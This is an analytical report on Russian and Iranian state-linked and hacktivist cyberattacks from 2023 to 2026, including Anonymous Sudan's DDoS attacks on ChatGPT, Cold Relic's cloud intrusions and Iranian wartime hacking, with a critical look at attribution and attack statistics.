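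RUSI based its study on a meeting of officials and researchers, so it reflects informed opinion rather than a comparison of attacks before and after sanctions. Saiz himself called for better data on the effects of sanctions. Until governments collect that data, the EU's statement that it is "significantly raising the costs" of Russian hacking remains untested.

Some sanctioned organisations have carried on. The United States sanctioned the Russian security company Positive Technologies and accused it of hosting conventions at which the FSB and GRU recruit. *Russian Cyber* (Soldatov and Borogan, 2026) describes how the company has since expanded in Africa, the Middle East and Asia. In May 2026 it signed agreements with six Indonesian universities. In August, Pakistani and Iranian students attended a two-week hacking camp that it held in Moscow with Russia's digital ministry. The sanctions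 may have driven away Western customers, but they did not stop the company from finding new ones or training hackers.

NoName057(16) may be even less vulnerable to sanctions. It survived the 2025 police operation against its servers, and an EU sanctions listing is unlikely to disrupt it more than that did.

### From one American organisation to the next

Google's *COLD RELIC* (November 2026) describes how Coldriver, which Google now calls Cold Relic, used one break-in to prepare another. The paper covers two American organisations but names neither. The first attack was in late 2025.

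The hackers already had the password of an administrator with full control of the first organisation's Google cloud accounts. They connected through a home internet address near the victim, because a login from a distant country might have set off an alarm. The administrator also had to approve each login on a second device, so the hackers kept sending requests until the administrator approved one, according to *Russian spies turn one cloud breach into a stepping stone* (Markovic, 2026).

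The hackers downloaded the organisation's entire cloud drive and its staff lists, and deleted security alerts that could have exposed them. They also registered their own passkeys, which replace a password with a digital key stored on a device. This let them back in after the organisation changed its passwords. They stayed for several months. Some employees had saved passwords in the cloud drive, and the hackers used these passwords to get into other accounts, including personal ones that an employer would not normally monitor.

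In 2026 a person posing as an employee of one organisation contacted someone at another on an encrypted messaging app. They talked for a while before the impostor sent links to a fake Microsoft login page. After logging in, the target saw a document relevant to the conversation, so nothing seemed wrong. The hackers then registered their own device on the account and downloaded large amounts of data from the target's cloud storage (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian cyber-espionage group used stolen cloud data to hack into organizations*).

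Cold Relic usually targets government officials, defence contractors and non-profit organisations in Europe and North America, so neither victim was necessarily a technology company. But the method would work just as well against one. Someone who advises a government on AI, for example, may also know people at a frontier developer, and people are more likely to trust a message from a colleague than one from a stranger. Google's August 2026 report on phishing describes groups with a similar interest in personal accounts. It links one of them, with moderate confidence, to APT29, the SVR hackers also known as Midnight Blizzard, according to Security Affairs' *Fake Conferences, OAuth and WhatsApp*.

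Cold Relic's actions can be explained without the war or the sanctions. Google has tracked the group since 2015 and describes its pace as steady, with new phishing as recently as November 2026. The second organisation's connection to the first seems to have mattered more than current events.

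## The 2023 attacks on Microsoft and ChatGPT by Anonymous Sudan

In November 2023, a month into the war between Israel and Hamas, a hacktivist group called Anonymous Sudan flooded ChatGPT with traffic and cited OpenAI's contacts with Israel as a reason. Many analysts and news outlets thought the group was a Russian front. US prosecutors later charged two Sudanese brothers with running it, on much better evidence than there is for the Russian theory.

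### Microsoft, June 2023

Anonymous Sudan appeared in January 2023 and spent its first months attacking websites in countries such as Sweden, the Netherlands and Israel. On 5 June it began a series of attacks on Microsoft. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of the two brothers quotes the group as saying that day that it attacked because the US Secretary of State had raised the possibility of an American invasion of Sudan.

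The first attack disrupted Outlook and Teams for more than two hours, and another followed the next morning, according to MSSP Alert. Later that week the group attacked the file-storage service OneDrive and the web portal of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft discloses detailed analysis of Layer 7 DDoS attacks*, 2023). It demanded $1 million to stop, calling the sum "peanuts for a company like you".

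Microsoft at first told reporters only about an unusual spike in traffic, according to Directions on Microsoft (2023). On 16 June, Microsoft (2023) confirmed that it was dealing with DDoS attacks, and a spokeswoman said Anonymous Sudan was behind them. There was no sign that the attackers had reached customers' data.

### ChatGPT, November and December 2023

OpenAI had four outages that the group claimed or that prosecutors' dates cover.

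| Date (Pacific time) | Outage | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November | Partial | About two and a half hours |
| 8 November, morning | Major | Just under two hours |
| 8 November, midday, to 9 November | Periodic | On and off for about 25 hours |
| 14 December | Intermittent | About 40 minutes |

The November attack came just after OpenAI announced new features, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, first blamed the outages on high demand, according to *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI*. That evening, in *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), OpenAI blamed "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". It did not say who was responsible.

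Anonymous Sudan posted its reasons for the attack at 15:05 on 8 November, almost five hours before OpenAI's statement (TechRadar's *ChatGPT is down again*). The timing made its claim more believable but did not prove it, because anyone could see that ChatGPT was down and guess why. The indictment is much stronger evidence, because prosecutors say that the attacks of 7 and 8 November came through the group's own server.

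The evidence for the December claim is weaker. Axios' *Anonymous Sudan hacking group sets sights on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI confirmed the outage but did not respond to questions about the group's claim. The indictment lists 145 acts by the group, including an attack on Dubai's airport on the day of the outage, but no December attack on OpenAI. The list is not meant to be complete, so the group may still have been responsible.

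Besides OpenAI, Anonymous Sudan attacked at least one other frontier developer. Prosecutors say it attacked a website for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, on 6 January 2024.

### Did OpenAI's conduct matter?

The group gave four reasons in November and added a fifth in December. The CyberWire's *Anonymous Sudan claims attacks on ChatGPT and Cloudflare* (2023) reproduces the first four.

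| Stated reason | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Altman had met Israeli officials and was willing to invest more in Israel | OpenAI's conduct |
| Weapons developers and intelligence agencies use AI, and Israel uses it against Palestinians | AI in general |
| OpenAI is American | Nationality |
| ChatGPT is biased towards Israel | OpenAI's product |
| The head of OpenAI's research platform had posted in support of Israel | One employee's conduct |

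Three of the five reasons the group gave concern things OpenAI, its product or its staff had done. The other two would apply to many other companies. The group did not accuse OpenAI of supplying weapons developers or Israeli intelligence, only of being in the same industry as the companies that supplied them. (Iran made its own accusations against AI companies in 2026.) If the group wanted to attack an American AI company, the obvious reason to pick OpenAI was its fame, since about 100 million people a week were using ChatGPT.

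Judging by its other victims, the group seems to have chosen targets more for their fame than for their conduct. In the ten days or so before the attack on OpenAI, it attacked CNN, the Washington Post, the Associated Press, Yahoo News, PayPal and the American retail chain Target. The news organisations fit its complaints about Western coverage of the war, but Target is harder to explain. Earlier victims included the gaming platform Steam and Archive of Our Own, a non-profit site for fan works. In July the group had announced that any American company could be a target.

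But the group's political motives were at least partly sincere. On 7 October, in the first hours of the Hamas attack, it began flooding the apps that warn Israelis of incoming rockets. Martin Estrada, the US attorney whose office brought the case, told the Washington Post, in an article carried by Stars and Stripes (2024), that the "predominance of the ideological motive" was unusual. The security firm CrowdStrike, which helped the investigation, thinks the brothers mainly wanted attention. Both could be right if the group chose which countries to attack out of anger and which companies to attack for publicity.

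Anonymous Sudan might well have attacked OpenAI even without the war in Gaza. The group had been attacking large American technology companies with the same basic method since at least March 2023, and in June it gave Sudan as its reason. The war gave it a new grievance and probably affected the timing of the attack.

### Why these floods are costly for a chatbot

The simplest DDoS attacks fill a company's internet connection with junk data, which its defences can often discard without close inspection. Anonymous Sudan usually attacked the application layer, the part of a service that reads a user's request and prepares the response. The group's requests resembled those of real users, so the victim's servers had to use some computing power on them, and the fake ones could be hard to identify.

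This is a bigger problem for a chatbot than for a news website. The website can prepare an article once and send copies to millions of readers, but a chatbot has to compute most of its answers from scratch on expensive processors. The company can therefore spend much more answering a request than the attacker spends sending it, which is almost nothing.

Suppose a chatbot can answer 1,000 questions a second and usually receives 800. An attacker adds 9,200 fake questions a second that the company can't distinguish from real ones. The chatbot can now answer only a tenth of the questions it receives, so about 80 of the 800 real ones get a response. To answer them all, the company would need ten times as many processors.

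Companies usually limit how many requests they accept, but a limit can also shut out real users. During the November attack, a user of OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, received a "Too Many Requests" error (Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals ChatGPT Is Being DDoS-ed*). OpenAI did not identify the failed systems in its status posts. The flood of requests may have overwhelmed a login system, or another system that handles requests before they reach the models, without making the models do much extra work.

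### Attacks for rent

Anonymous Sudan also rented out its attack tool, which it called Skynet, Godzilla or InfraShutdown. The tool hid where an attack came from by sending its traffic through rented servers and then through other people's badly configured machines, according to Krebs on Security (2024).

The attack on OpenAI helped advertise the group's DDoS tool. On 11 November, three days after ChatGPT went down, the group offered access to the tool for $100 a day or $600 a week. It had also attacked Cloudflare, which protects websites from DDoS attacks, on 9 November, and three days later it was selling what it described as a way around Cloudflare's protection for $5,000. Tom Scholl of Amazon Web Services, which helped the investigators, called the group's big attacks a form of marketing (CyberScoop's *Alleged Anonymous Sudan leaders charged, prolific gang’s tool disabled*).

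Anonymous Sudan rented its attack tool to paying customers, which makes the group's own attacks hard to count. FBI agent Elliott Peterson's *Affidavit* reports that the tool had more than 100 users, including the administrators, and launched over 35,000 attacks in about a year. The group publicly claimed only hundreds. Someone who traced an attack to the tool could easily have mistaken a customer's attack for a political one by the group.

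### Why analysts blamed Russia

In *‘Hactivists’ who targeted Microsoft claim they’re working for Sudan*, Robertson and Gallagher (2023) set out the case that Anonymous Sudan was a Russian front, a few weeks after the Microsoft attacks. Truesec, a Swedish security firm, had concluded in February that the group was a Russian information operation meant to present Russia as a friend of Muslims. The group had attacked Swedish companies after a man burned a Koran in Stockholm. Sweden needed Turkey's approval to join NATO at the time, so a quarrel between Sweden and Muslim countries would have suited Russia.

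Anonymous Sudan showed other signs of a link to Russia. It worked with the pro-Russian hacktivists of Killnet, posted in Russian as well as English and Arabic, and supported the Kremlin during the Wagner mercenaries' mutiny in June 2023. Its attacks were also unusually powerful. The Israeli security firm Check Point described one that reached 35 million requests a second, compared with about 240,000 in a typical attack.

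The theory that Anonymous Sudan worked for Russia was reasonable in early 2023, but it relied heavily on the group's targets and timing. Most of the countries that support Ukraine are Western, and a Sudanese nationalist or an Islamist might attack the same countries for different reasons. The group's spokesman made much the same argument when he denied working for Russia, telling Bloomberg that countries hostile to Islam were also hostile to Russia.

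Some of the group's later attacks fit the theory badly. In July 2023 it attacked government services, banks and hospitals in Kenya, complaining that Kenya had questioned the sovereignty of Sudan's government. It also attacked telecoms companies in Chad and Egypt. Russia could have had some reason to disrupt these countries, but a simpler explanation is that the group was Sudanese and acting on its own grievances.

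By the time of the ChatGPT attack, some outlets were treating the theory of a Russian link as settled. The CyberWire called the group "the Kremlin front it is". Insurance Journal's *Russia-Linked Hackers Claim Credit for OpenAI Outage* (2023), a Bloomberg story, stated the link as fact in its headline, but its text attributed the link to researchers and included the group's denial.

### The evidence against the brothers

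The FBI's case relies on the group's own computers and accounts rather than on its choice of victims. After the group attacked PayPal, the company investigated and found customer accounts that it thought the hackers were using. Email records connected to those accounts led Peterson to Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer, who was in his early twenties.

The FBI also bought access to the tool for $600 in bitcoin from a seller using the name WilfordCEO. After searching the group's servers, Peterson matched many of the attacks the group had claimed to attacks launched from the administrator's account. His own test attacks also appeared in the records, which was a good check on their accuracy.

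Peterson then interviewed one of Ahmed Omer's siblings, who said he had written code for the tool. During the interview, the group announced that it had started an attack on the United Arab Emirates. At Peterson's request, the sibling phoned Ahmed Omer. The sibling then said that he had asked Ahmed Omer to stop the attack and that it had stopped. The group's post about the attack disappeared. According to the affidavit, Ahmed Omer admitted in an interview on 20 March 2024 that he was WilfordCEO and helped run Anonymous Sudan.

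The indictment also suggests an explanation for some of the Russian connections that would not implicate the Kremlin. In January 2023, after attacking Dutch airports, Ahmed Omer allegedly asked another Telegram user whether he ran a channel called Anonymous Russia, and then asked him to share his group's post. Someone already in a Russian operation would probably not have needed to ask, so the request looks more like a new group's attempt to reach a larger group's audience.

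Peterson rejected the Russian theory, though he noted that the group sometimes seemed to act together with Killnet. Officials also saw no sign that a government was funding the group, according to Axios' *Feds unmask duo running one of the most prolific hacker gangs* (2024). The prosecutors have been willing to blame Moscow in another case. A grand jury in the same Californian district has indicted a Ukrainian woman over her alleged work for groups that the US Department of Justice calls Russian state-sponsored, according to its *Justice Department Announces Actions to Combat Two Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Criminal Hacking Groups*.

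The indictment leaves three other members unnamed: an operator, a developer and a spokesperson. It describes only the operator's and developer's identities as known to the grand jury. One of the three could have had Russian contacts that prosecutors have not disclosed, but that would not make the group a Russian front, because the FBI found that Ahmed Omer was running the attacks.

### The prosecution since 2024

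Authorities in a country that the United States has not named arrested the brothers in March 2024, and the FBI seized their tool. On 16 October, prosecutors announced that they had charged both brothers with conspiracy to damage computers. Ahmed Omer faces three further charges, over the attacks on Microsoft, the video game company Riot Games and a Los Angeles hospital that had to redirect emergency patients. He could receive a life sentence, and his brother Alaa up to five years. The Justice Department put the damage to American victims at more than $10 million, according to Flashpoint's *Two Sudanese Nationals Indicted for Alleged Role in Anonymous Sudan Cyberattacks* (2024).

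At the time, Estrada declined to say whether the United States would seek their extradition. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an extradition, a plea or a trial, so no court has tested the evidence.

The group's silence after the arrests supports the prosecutors' account, because a state that had lost two contractors could have hired others to keep operating under the group's well-known name. CrowdStrike saw no activity from the group between the arrests and the indictment seven months later, whereas NoName057(16) carried on after the police operation against it.

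### Reading later hacktivist claims

The ChatGPT outages of late 2023 are evidence that a war can bring in attackers who belong to none of the three states. Two young men with rented servers could disrupt ChatGPT, so a claim of responsibility during a crisis does not show that a government was involved, even if the attack suits one. Anyone counting Russian attacks on frontier developers at the time would probably have included the outages, and might have concluded that Russia was starting to target AI companies.

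Whether a group carried out an attack is a separate question from who controls it. Anonymous Sudan probably caused the November outages, as it claimed, but many people who believed the claim also wrongly believed that Russia controlled the group. The evidence against Russian control became public 11 months after the attack, which is a good reason to treat attributions made in the first days of a crisis as provisional.

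## The June 2025 strikes on Iran

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Pro-Iranian hacktivists responded with many claimed DDoS attacks, but there is little public evidence that they seriously damaged any Western company. Hackers working for the Iranian state seem to have spent much of the war spying, and the best-documented cases were in Israel.

### What Iran had done before

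Forecasts in 2025 relied heavily on two precedents. The first began in December 2011, when hackers started flooding the websites of American banks with traffic. The attacks were sporadic until September 2012, then came almost weekly until May 2013, from Tuesday to Thursday during American business hours. According to the Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians*, the attacks hit 46 companies, mostly in finance, on more than 176 days. They locked hundreds of thousands of customers out of online banking and cost the banks tens of millions of dollars. In 2016 prosecutors charged seven Iranians who worked for two companies that the IRGC allegedly sponsored.

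The usual explanation is that Iran attacked US banks in retaliation for sanctions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Denial of service attacks against U.S. banks in 2012–2013* notes that the press reported this as the view of US intelligence at the time. Banks were a fitting target because Washington was cutting Iranian banks off from the financial system.

A secret NSA document from April 2013, which Edward Snowden leaked, describes the motive more broadly. According to The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015), intercepted communications indicated retaliation for Western activities "against Iran's nuclear sector", and senior Iranian officials knew about the attacks. Those activities could include sanctions and Stuxnet, the American and Israeli malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. The case for retaliation is strong because it relies on intercepts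 and not just timing, but it is less clear which Western act Iran was retaliating for.

The other precedent is the response to the American drone strike that killed General Soleimani in January 2020. KVIA's *Hacking attempts originating in Iran nearly triple following Soleimani strike, researchers say* cites figures from the internet company Cloudflare showing that attacks from Iranian internet addresses nearly tripled worldwide over 48 hours. The attacks had limited success, and the visible damage was mostly vandalism, such as the defacement of a US government library website that USIP's *The Invisible U.S.-Iran Cyber War* describes.

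US prosecutors later charged two young men with replacing the content of about 51 websites hosted in the United States, mostly with pictures of Soleimani. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Alleged Hackers Charged with Defacing Websites Following Killing of Qasem Soleimani*, one of them, an Iranian aged about 19, claimed to have defaced more than 1,100 websites since 2018. His partner had started giving him access to hacked websites about a week before Soleimani was killed. They used the defacements to post about the killing, but they would probably have defaced websites that month without it.

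The vandals acted within hours, while the bank campaign took nine months to reach its full pace. If Iran had tried to repeat the bank campaign in 2025, the 12-day war could have ended long before anyone noticed the attacks.

### Twelve days in June

Much of the record of online activity in the war's first week comes from *Hybrid Warfare Unfolded* (2025) by Radware, an Israeli company that sells protection against DDoS attacks.

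- **13 June:** Israel bombs Iranian nuclear and military sites, and Iran fires missiles at Israel. A hacktivist group called Mr Hamza and three others announce a joint campaign against Israel, the United States and Britain.
- **14 June:** hacktivists claim 40 DDoS attacks on Israel, the most in a day that week.
- **17 June:** a group called DieNet threatens to attack the United States if it "joins the war against Iran". Predatory Sparrow, which many analysts consider an Israeli front, claims to have destroyed the data of Iran's state-owned Bank Sepah.
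- **18 June:** Predatory Sparrow announces that it has broken into Nobitex, an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange.
- **22 June:** the United States bombs three Iranian nuclear sites (it is still the evening of 21 June in Washington).
- **23 June:** hacktivists announce more attacks on American companies, and Iran fires missiles at an American air base in Qatar.
- **24 June:** a ceasefire takes effect.

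Mr Hamza's announcement came nine days before the American strikes, so those strikes cannot have started the campaign against American targets. DieNet had already attacked American organisations.

### What the hackers claimed and what they damaged

After the American strikes, two groups claimed DDoS attacks on more than a dozen aviation firms, banks and oil companies (Klepper, *Pro-Iran hackers are back at work after air strikes*, 2025). Cyble's *Hacktivists Launch DDoS Attacks at U.S. Government Websites Following Iran Bombings* (2025) also lists US Air Force websites and major defence companies among the claimed targets. Klepper reported on 25 June that the attacks had not caused widespread disruption to critical infrastructure or the economy.

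The best-known American victim was Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, which went down briefly. *Digital frontlines*, an analysis for the Middle East Institute (Khorrami, 2025), blames hackers affiliated with Tehran. But Trump had announced the strikes on Truth Social, so a rush of readers could have contributed to the outage. As with ChatGPT in 2023, anyone could see that the site was down and claim credit.

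Hackers claimed larger attacks on Israel. One group claimed to have shut down Israeli radio stations. Another, Handala, claimed to have stolen more than two terabytes of data from Israeli firms, according to The New Arab's *Iran-linked hackers launch wave of cyberattacks on Israel* (2025).

Handala's claims deserve more attention than most. The FBI later tied the group to Iran's intelligence services, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and Check Point Research, part of an Israeli security firm, lists a Handala wiper among the attacks it tracked in June 2025. This suggests the group could do real damage, but does not confirm that it stole two terabytes.

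The most damaging known cyberattacks of the war hit Iranian companies. Bank Sepah's customers could not withdraw cash or use their cards, and Nobitex lost between $80 million and $90 million. Khorrami judges Iran's cyber response "largely ineffective in operational terms".

He still sees progress in how well Iran coordinated its hacking with disinformation and missile strikes. The DDoS attacks are weak evidence of this, because many of the pro-Iranian groups came from other countries in the Middle East and Asia and may have acted without instructions from Tehran. Iran's use of hacked cameras is better evidence, since the footage was useful to the people firing the missiles.

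### The notice of 30 June

American agencies had predicted the hacktivist attacks reasonably well. On the day of the American strikes, the Department of Homeland Security's *NTAS Bulletin* (2025) called low-level attacks by pro-Iranian hacktivists "likely" and said that hackers affiliated with the Iranian government "may" attack.

Six days after the ceasefire, CISA, the FBI, the NSA and the Defense Department's cyber crime centre published a longer notice, *Iranian Cyber Actors May Target Vulnerable US Networks and Entities of Interest* (2025). The agencies warned that DDoS attacks on American and Israeli websites would probably increase significantly, and that Iranian hackers might work with ransomware gangs. They considered defence companies at greater risk, especially those with holdings in, or relationships with, Israeli research and defence firms. But much of their advice was for organisations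 that were simply easy to attack, such as those with default passwords or outdated software.

The agencies reported no major Iranian attack after the strikes. In CISA's accompanying press release, they said they had seen no indications of "a coordinated campaign of malicious cyber activity in the U.S." attributable to Iran.

This did not rule out smaller or hidden attacks. Independent hacktivists could flood American websites with traffic without a coordinated campaign. Spying often takes months to discover, so it was too early to know whether any had occurred. The agencies also noted that defacements and leaks by pro-Iranian hacktivists had been increasing for several months, so some of the June activity continued a trend that began before the war.

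The notice's detailed examples were older. Between November 2023 and January 2024, during the Israel-Hamas war, hackers linked to the IRGC broke into Israeli-made industrial controllers around the world. The victims included dozens of American organisations in water, energy, food manufacturing and health care. Many of the devices were connected to the internet with a default password or no password.

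That campaign combined retaliation with opportunism. The hackers chose a product because it was Israeli and then attacked anyone who had left it exposed, so an American water company could become a victim even if that product was its only connection to Israel.

### The 700 percent surge

The most widely repeated statistic from the war is Radware's figure of a 700 percent increase in cyberattacks on Israel. CTech's *Cyberattacks against Israel surge 700% in two days, says Radware* reports that the company compared the two days after 12 June with "the period immediately before". The figure includes DDoS attacks, attempted break-ins, data theft and the spread of malware.

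A 700 percent increase means eight times as many attacks, but CTech does not give the number of attacks in either period or the length of the earlier one. It is also unclear what Radware counted as one attack, so brief floods of traffic could account for most of the increase.

The size of the increase depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose Israel faced 80 attacks a day at the start of the war (all numbers here are invented). That would be a 700 percent increase over 10 a day just before the war, a 300 percent increase over an average of 20 a day in the previous month, and a 100 percent increase over 40 a day during an earlier round of fighting.

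According to Radware's report of 18 June, hacktivists had claimed roughly 30 DDoS attacks a day on Israel since the war began. This is clearer than the 700 percent figure, which the report does not repeat. If these claims had also risen by 700 percent, there would have been about four a day before the war, which is plausible. The war probably did cause a real increase, but Radware counted attacks that hackers claimed, so its figure does not show how many websites went down.

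Two later writers applied the figure to more than those two days without citing a new measurement. In August, Khorrami wrote in assessing the whole war that the volume of attacks had increased "by over 700%". Al Majalla's *Beyond the ceasefire, the Iran-Israel cyber war still rages on* (2025) describes a surge of 700 percent "following" the war.

The equivalent figure for the United States has similar problems. *Mr Hamza, Mysterious Team Bangladesh, and Keynous+ led a massive surge* (2025), a TechRadar story, quotes Radware's Pascal Geenens as saying that DDoS claims surged by 800 percent "between June 21 and 22". Radware may have combined the two days or compared one with the other. If the baseline was a single day, a rise from 2 claims to 18 would be an 800 percent increase. The story also reports a "900% drop" as hacktivists turned from Israel to the United States, which is impossible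 because a count cannot fall by more than 100 percent.

If the hacktivists did switch countries, groups that were already active carried out much of the surge in attacks on American targets. The mix of victims would then have changed more than the total number of attacks.

Worldwide traffic data show a much smaller change. June accounted for nearly 38 percent of the DDoS activity that Cloudflare observed in the second quarter (*Hyper-volumetric DDoS attacks skyrocket*, 2025), so an average day in June had about 25 percent more activity than one in April or May. These data are not specific to the war and cannot rule out a surge against Israel, but they suggest that any such surge was small compared with the ordinary volume of attacks.

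### Spying on academics and watching missiles land

Check Point Research's *Iranian Educated Manticore Targets Leading Tech Academics* (2025) describes a quieter, more carefully aimed phishing campaign by Educated Manticore, a group Check Point links to the IRGC's intelligence organisation. From mid-June, the hackers posed as employees of cybersecurity companies and contacted leading computer science and cybersecurity experts at Israeli universities by email or WhatsApp.

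The hackers' first message contained no link. They built trust over several messages, proposed an online meeting and asked for the target's email address. Then they sent a link to a fake Google login page with the address already filled in. If the target typed a password and the security code from their phone, the hackers could immediately use both on the real Google site. The page also recorded every keystroke, so the hackers could learn part of a password even if the target became suspicious and stopped typing.

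Some targets became suspicious. One noticed that the sender had spelled her own name two ways, and another refused to use the link. Check Point does not report how many people the hackers fooled in June.

This campaign began before the war. Check Point believes the group started using the phishing pages in January 2025 and had since registered many web addresses for them. The group had also targeted Israelis with fake meeting invitations for years. In June it changed its disguise and focused on technology experts, whose email might have contained defence research or contacts in the security industry. The hackers copied Google's login page and hosted some of their fake meeting invitations on its website service, but they were not targeting Google itself.

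Iran also tried to use Israeli security cameras to see where its missiles were landing. Refael Franco, a former Israeli cybersecurity official, warned on the radio that Iranians had spent two or three days trying to connect to private cameras to improve their aim. According to The Record's *Israeli officials say Iran exploiting security cameras to guide missile strikes*, he gave no specific evidence, but Israel's National Cyber Directorate confirmed that cameras had increasingly become a target.

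The directorate's head, Yossi Karadi, later said, for example, that Iranian forces took control of a street camera outside the Weizmann Institute of Science just before a missile hit the building (ASIS International, 2026). The timing suggests they wanted to watch the impact. In March 2026 Check Point Research also concluded that Iran had probably used hacked cameras in the June war to assess damage or correct its aim.

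Like the cameras the GRU targeted near the Ukrainian border, these cameras were useful because of their location. The war clearly explains Iran's interest in them, since a month earlier there were no missile strikes on Tel Aviv for it to observe.

Jake Williams, a former NSA cybersecurity expert, told Klepper it was "fairly certain" that Iran was using its limited resources to find out what Israel and the United States might do next, rather than to attack American companies. The phishing and the cameras fit his view, but they don't prove it, because both were in Israel.

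### Why banks and defence firms, and not technology companies?

Truth Social is the only American technology company publicly known to have had an outage linked to the June attacks, and the hackers probably chose it because it belongs to Trump. No frontier developer has been publicly named as a victim. There may have been other victims, since spies keep their attacks secret and hacktivists may not announce all of theirs.

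Defence companies had the most direct connection to the war because they make the aircraft and bombs. Banks and oil companies were less directly connected, but American sanctions had restricted Iran's banking and oil industries for years, so attacks on the same industries in the United States would be a response in kind. The NSA document describes an earlier response in kind. A cyberattack hit Iran's oil industry in April 2012, and that August Iran attacked Saudi Aramco, destroying data on tens of thousands of computers. In June 2025, Predatory Sparrow's attack on Bank Sepah gave pro-Iranian hackers another reason to attack banks.

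Publicity is another likely reason. Alexandra Rose of the security firm Sophos said in March 2026 that Iran-affiliated hackers want to "make a little bit of a show of it" by taking down a famous American brand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran War Puts Companies, Infrastructure on Cyber Threat Alert* (2026). A bank suits this purpose because its customers notice as soon as they cannot log in.

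By that reasoning, large technology companies should have been attractive targets too. They may have been harder to knock offline, since many of them handle enormous amounts of traffic. But Anonymous Sudan had disrupted Microsoft and ChatGPT in 2023, so such attacks were possible with a good enough tool. Perhaps the hacktivists of June 2025 had weaker tools or did not yet associate AI companies with the bombing. There isn't enough public evidence to choose between these explanations.

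In Israel, telecommunications companies made up about 12 percent of the claimed DDoS targets in Radware's count, media and internet companies another 9 percent, and banks and other financial firms only about 5 percent. Attackers may therefore have focused on banks only in the United States, or journalists may have been more likely to report claims about banks.

### From the ceasefire to February 2026

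The hacking continued after the ceasefire. On 1 July a group linked to Iran threatened to release 100 gigabytes of emails that it said came from Trump's associates. Al Majalla treats this as part of Iran's response to American support for Israel. The threat may well have been a response, but the theft could have happened earlier, since US prosecutors charged three Iranians in 2024 with trying to hack Trump's presidential campaign. On the same day, 1 July, pro-Iranian hacktivists claimed a ransomware attack on the American company KVE Metals.

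Spying on Western companies also continued. Check Point Research's *Nimbus Manticore Deploys New Malware Targeting Europe* (September 2025) describes a long-running campaign by a group that impersonated aerospace, defence and telecommunications companies. The group targeted defence manufacturers, telecommunications and aviation, increasingly in Denmark, Sweden and Portugal. These industries were already useful to Iran's military before the war. The shift towards Western Europe came around the time of the war, but retaliation is an unlikely explanation because none of the three countries had bombed Iran.

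It is hard to tell whether the number of attacks returned to its earlier level. Nearly 40 percent of the hacktivist DDoS activity that Radware tracked in the first five days of the war targeted Israel. Ynet's *Israel ranks first worldwide as target of geopolitical cyberattacks* (2026), which also draws on Radware, puts Israel's share of politically motivated cyberattacks for all of 2025 at about 12 percent. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that hacktivists turned to other targets once the bombing stopped. Attacks on Israeli organisations still became almost daily in 2025.

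The Citizen's *Iran cyberattacks on Israel surged in 2026* (2026) reports that Israel registered about 1,600 hostile cyber incidents in June 2025 and 4,800 in June 2026. Without figures for the months before and between, these totals don't show how much the 2025 war added or how quickly its effect faded. No comparable public count exists for Western technology companies.

Some of the later activity also came before a crisis. Check Point found new attempts to hack cameras on 14 January 2026, when protests against the Iranian government peaked and Iran had temporarily closed its airspace because it feared an attack. The hackers may have been preparing to observe missile strikes again. The war resumed on 28 February, and larger attacks on companies followed, including one in March that temporarily crippled the American medical technology maker Stryker.

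## Iranian cyberattacks on companies in the 2026 war

Hackers linked to Iran did much more visible damage in the West in 2026 than in June 2025. They erased data at the American medical technology company Stryker, and France accuses them of turning up the freezers in about 700 French shops. Most victims seem to have had exposed equipment and no part in the war. No Iranian break-in at a frontier AI developer has been publicly confirmed.

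### The war from February to December

| 2026 | The war | The hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Late February | The United States and Israel attack Iran on 28 February and kill its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei | Hackers install backdoors at several American companies |
| March | Iran fires missiles and drones at Israel and Gulf states and blocks the Strait of Hormuz | Attacks on Stryker and the Los Angeles transit system |
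| April to June | A ceasefire begins on 8 April; the United States and Iran sign a memorandum on ending the war on 17 June | American agencies warn of attacks on industrial equipment; the group Handala announces a pause |
| July and August | The ceasefire collapses on 8 July | Attacks on American water systems, shops on military bases, and ships |
| October and November | Talks stall | Attacks on refrigeration in France, then across Europe |
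| December | The US blockade of Iranian ports continues | Attacks on exposed water and energy equipment in the United States and Britain |

By early December the two sides had still not reached a settlement. They were exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start of the war, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). CBS News' *Live Updates* reported on 4 December that more tankers had come under attack in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran's top security official said the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were non-negotiable.

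The timing of the hacking roughly matched that of the fighting. *French officials accuse Iran of being behind refrigerator hacks* (Satter and Stargardter, 2026) lists disruptive attacks in March, July, August and October, but none during the ceasefire. Four incidents are too few to prove a connection, and the hackers may have spent the ceasefire breaking into systems they attacked later.

### Backdoors at American companies

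Researchers at the security firms Symantec and Carbon Black found evidence that Iranian hackers had installed backdoors on several American companies' networks in late February, according to Axios' *First cyberattacks of war hint at Iran's playbook against U.S.* The article does not name the companies or report any disruption at them.

The war began on February 28, so the hackers had probably chosen most of these companies before the bombing started. If so, they were not retaliating for it. They may have been preparing for a war, since American forces had been massing in the region for weeks, or carrying out ordinary espionage.

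### Stryker and the FBI director's photos

In March, hackers wiped data from the systems of Stryker, a large medical equipment supplier based in Michigan. The attack disrupted medical supply chains, and the company's online ordering system was still offline nearly a week later. Handala, which had claimed large thefts of Israeli data in June 2025, said it carried out the attack in retaliation for strikes that had killed Iranian schoolchildren (Klepper, 2026, *Shaky ceasefire unlikely to stop cyberattacks from Iran-linked hackers for long*).

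Klepper says Handala operates independently of Tehran, but CSIS calls it state-affiliated and links the Stryker attack to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security. The FBI has also tied the group to Iranian intelligence, so a state link seems more likely than not.

Handala's stated reason explains why it would attack an American company, but not why it chose Stryker. The hackers may already have had access to Stryker's systems when the war began, since wiping them takes preparation. A medical supplier also suits a group that wants attention, because hospitals notice when deliveries stop.

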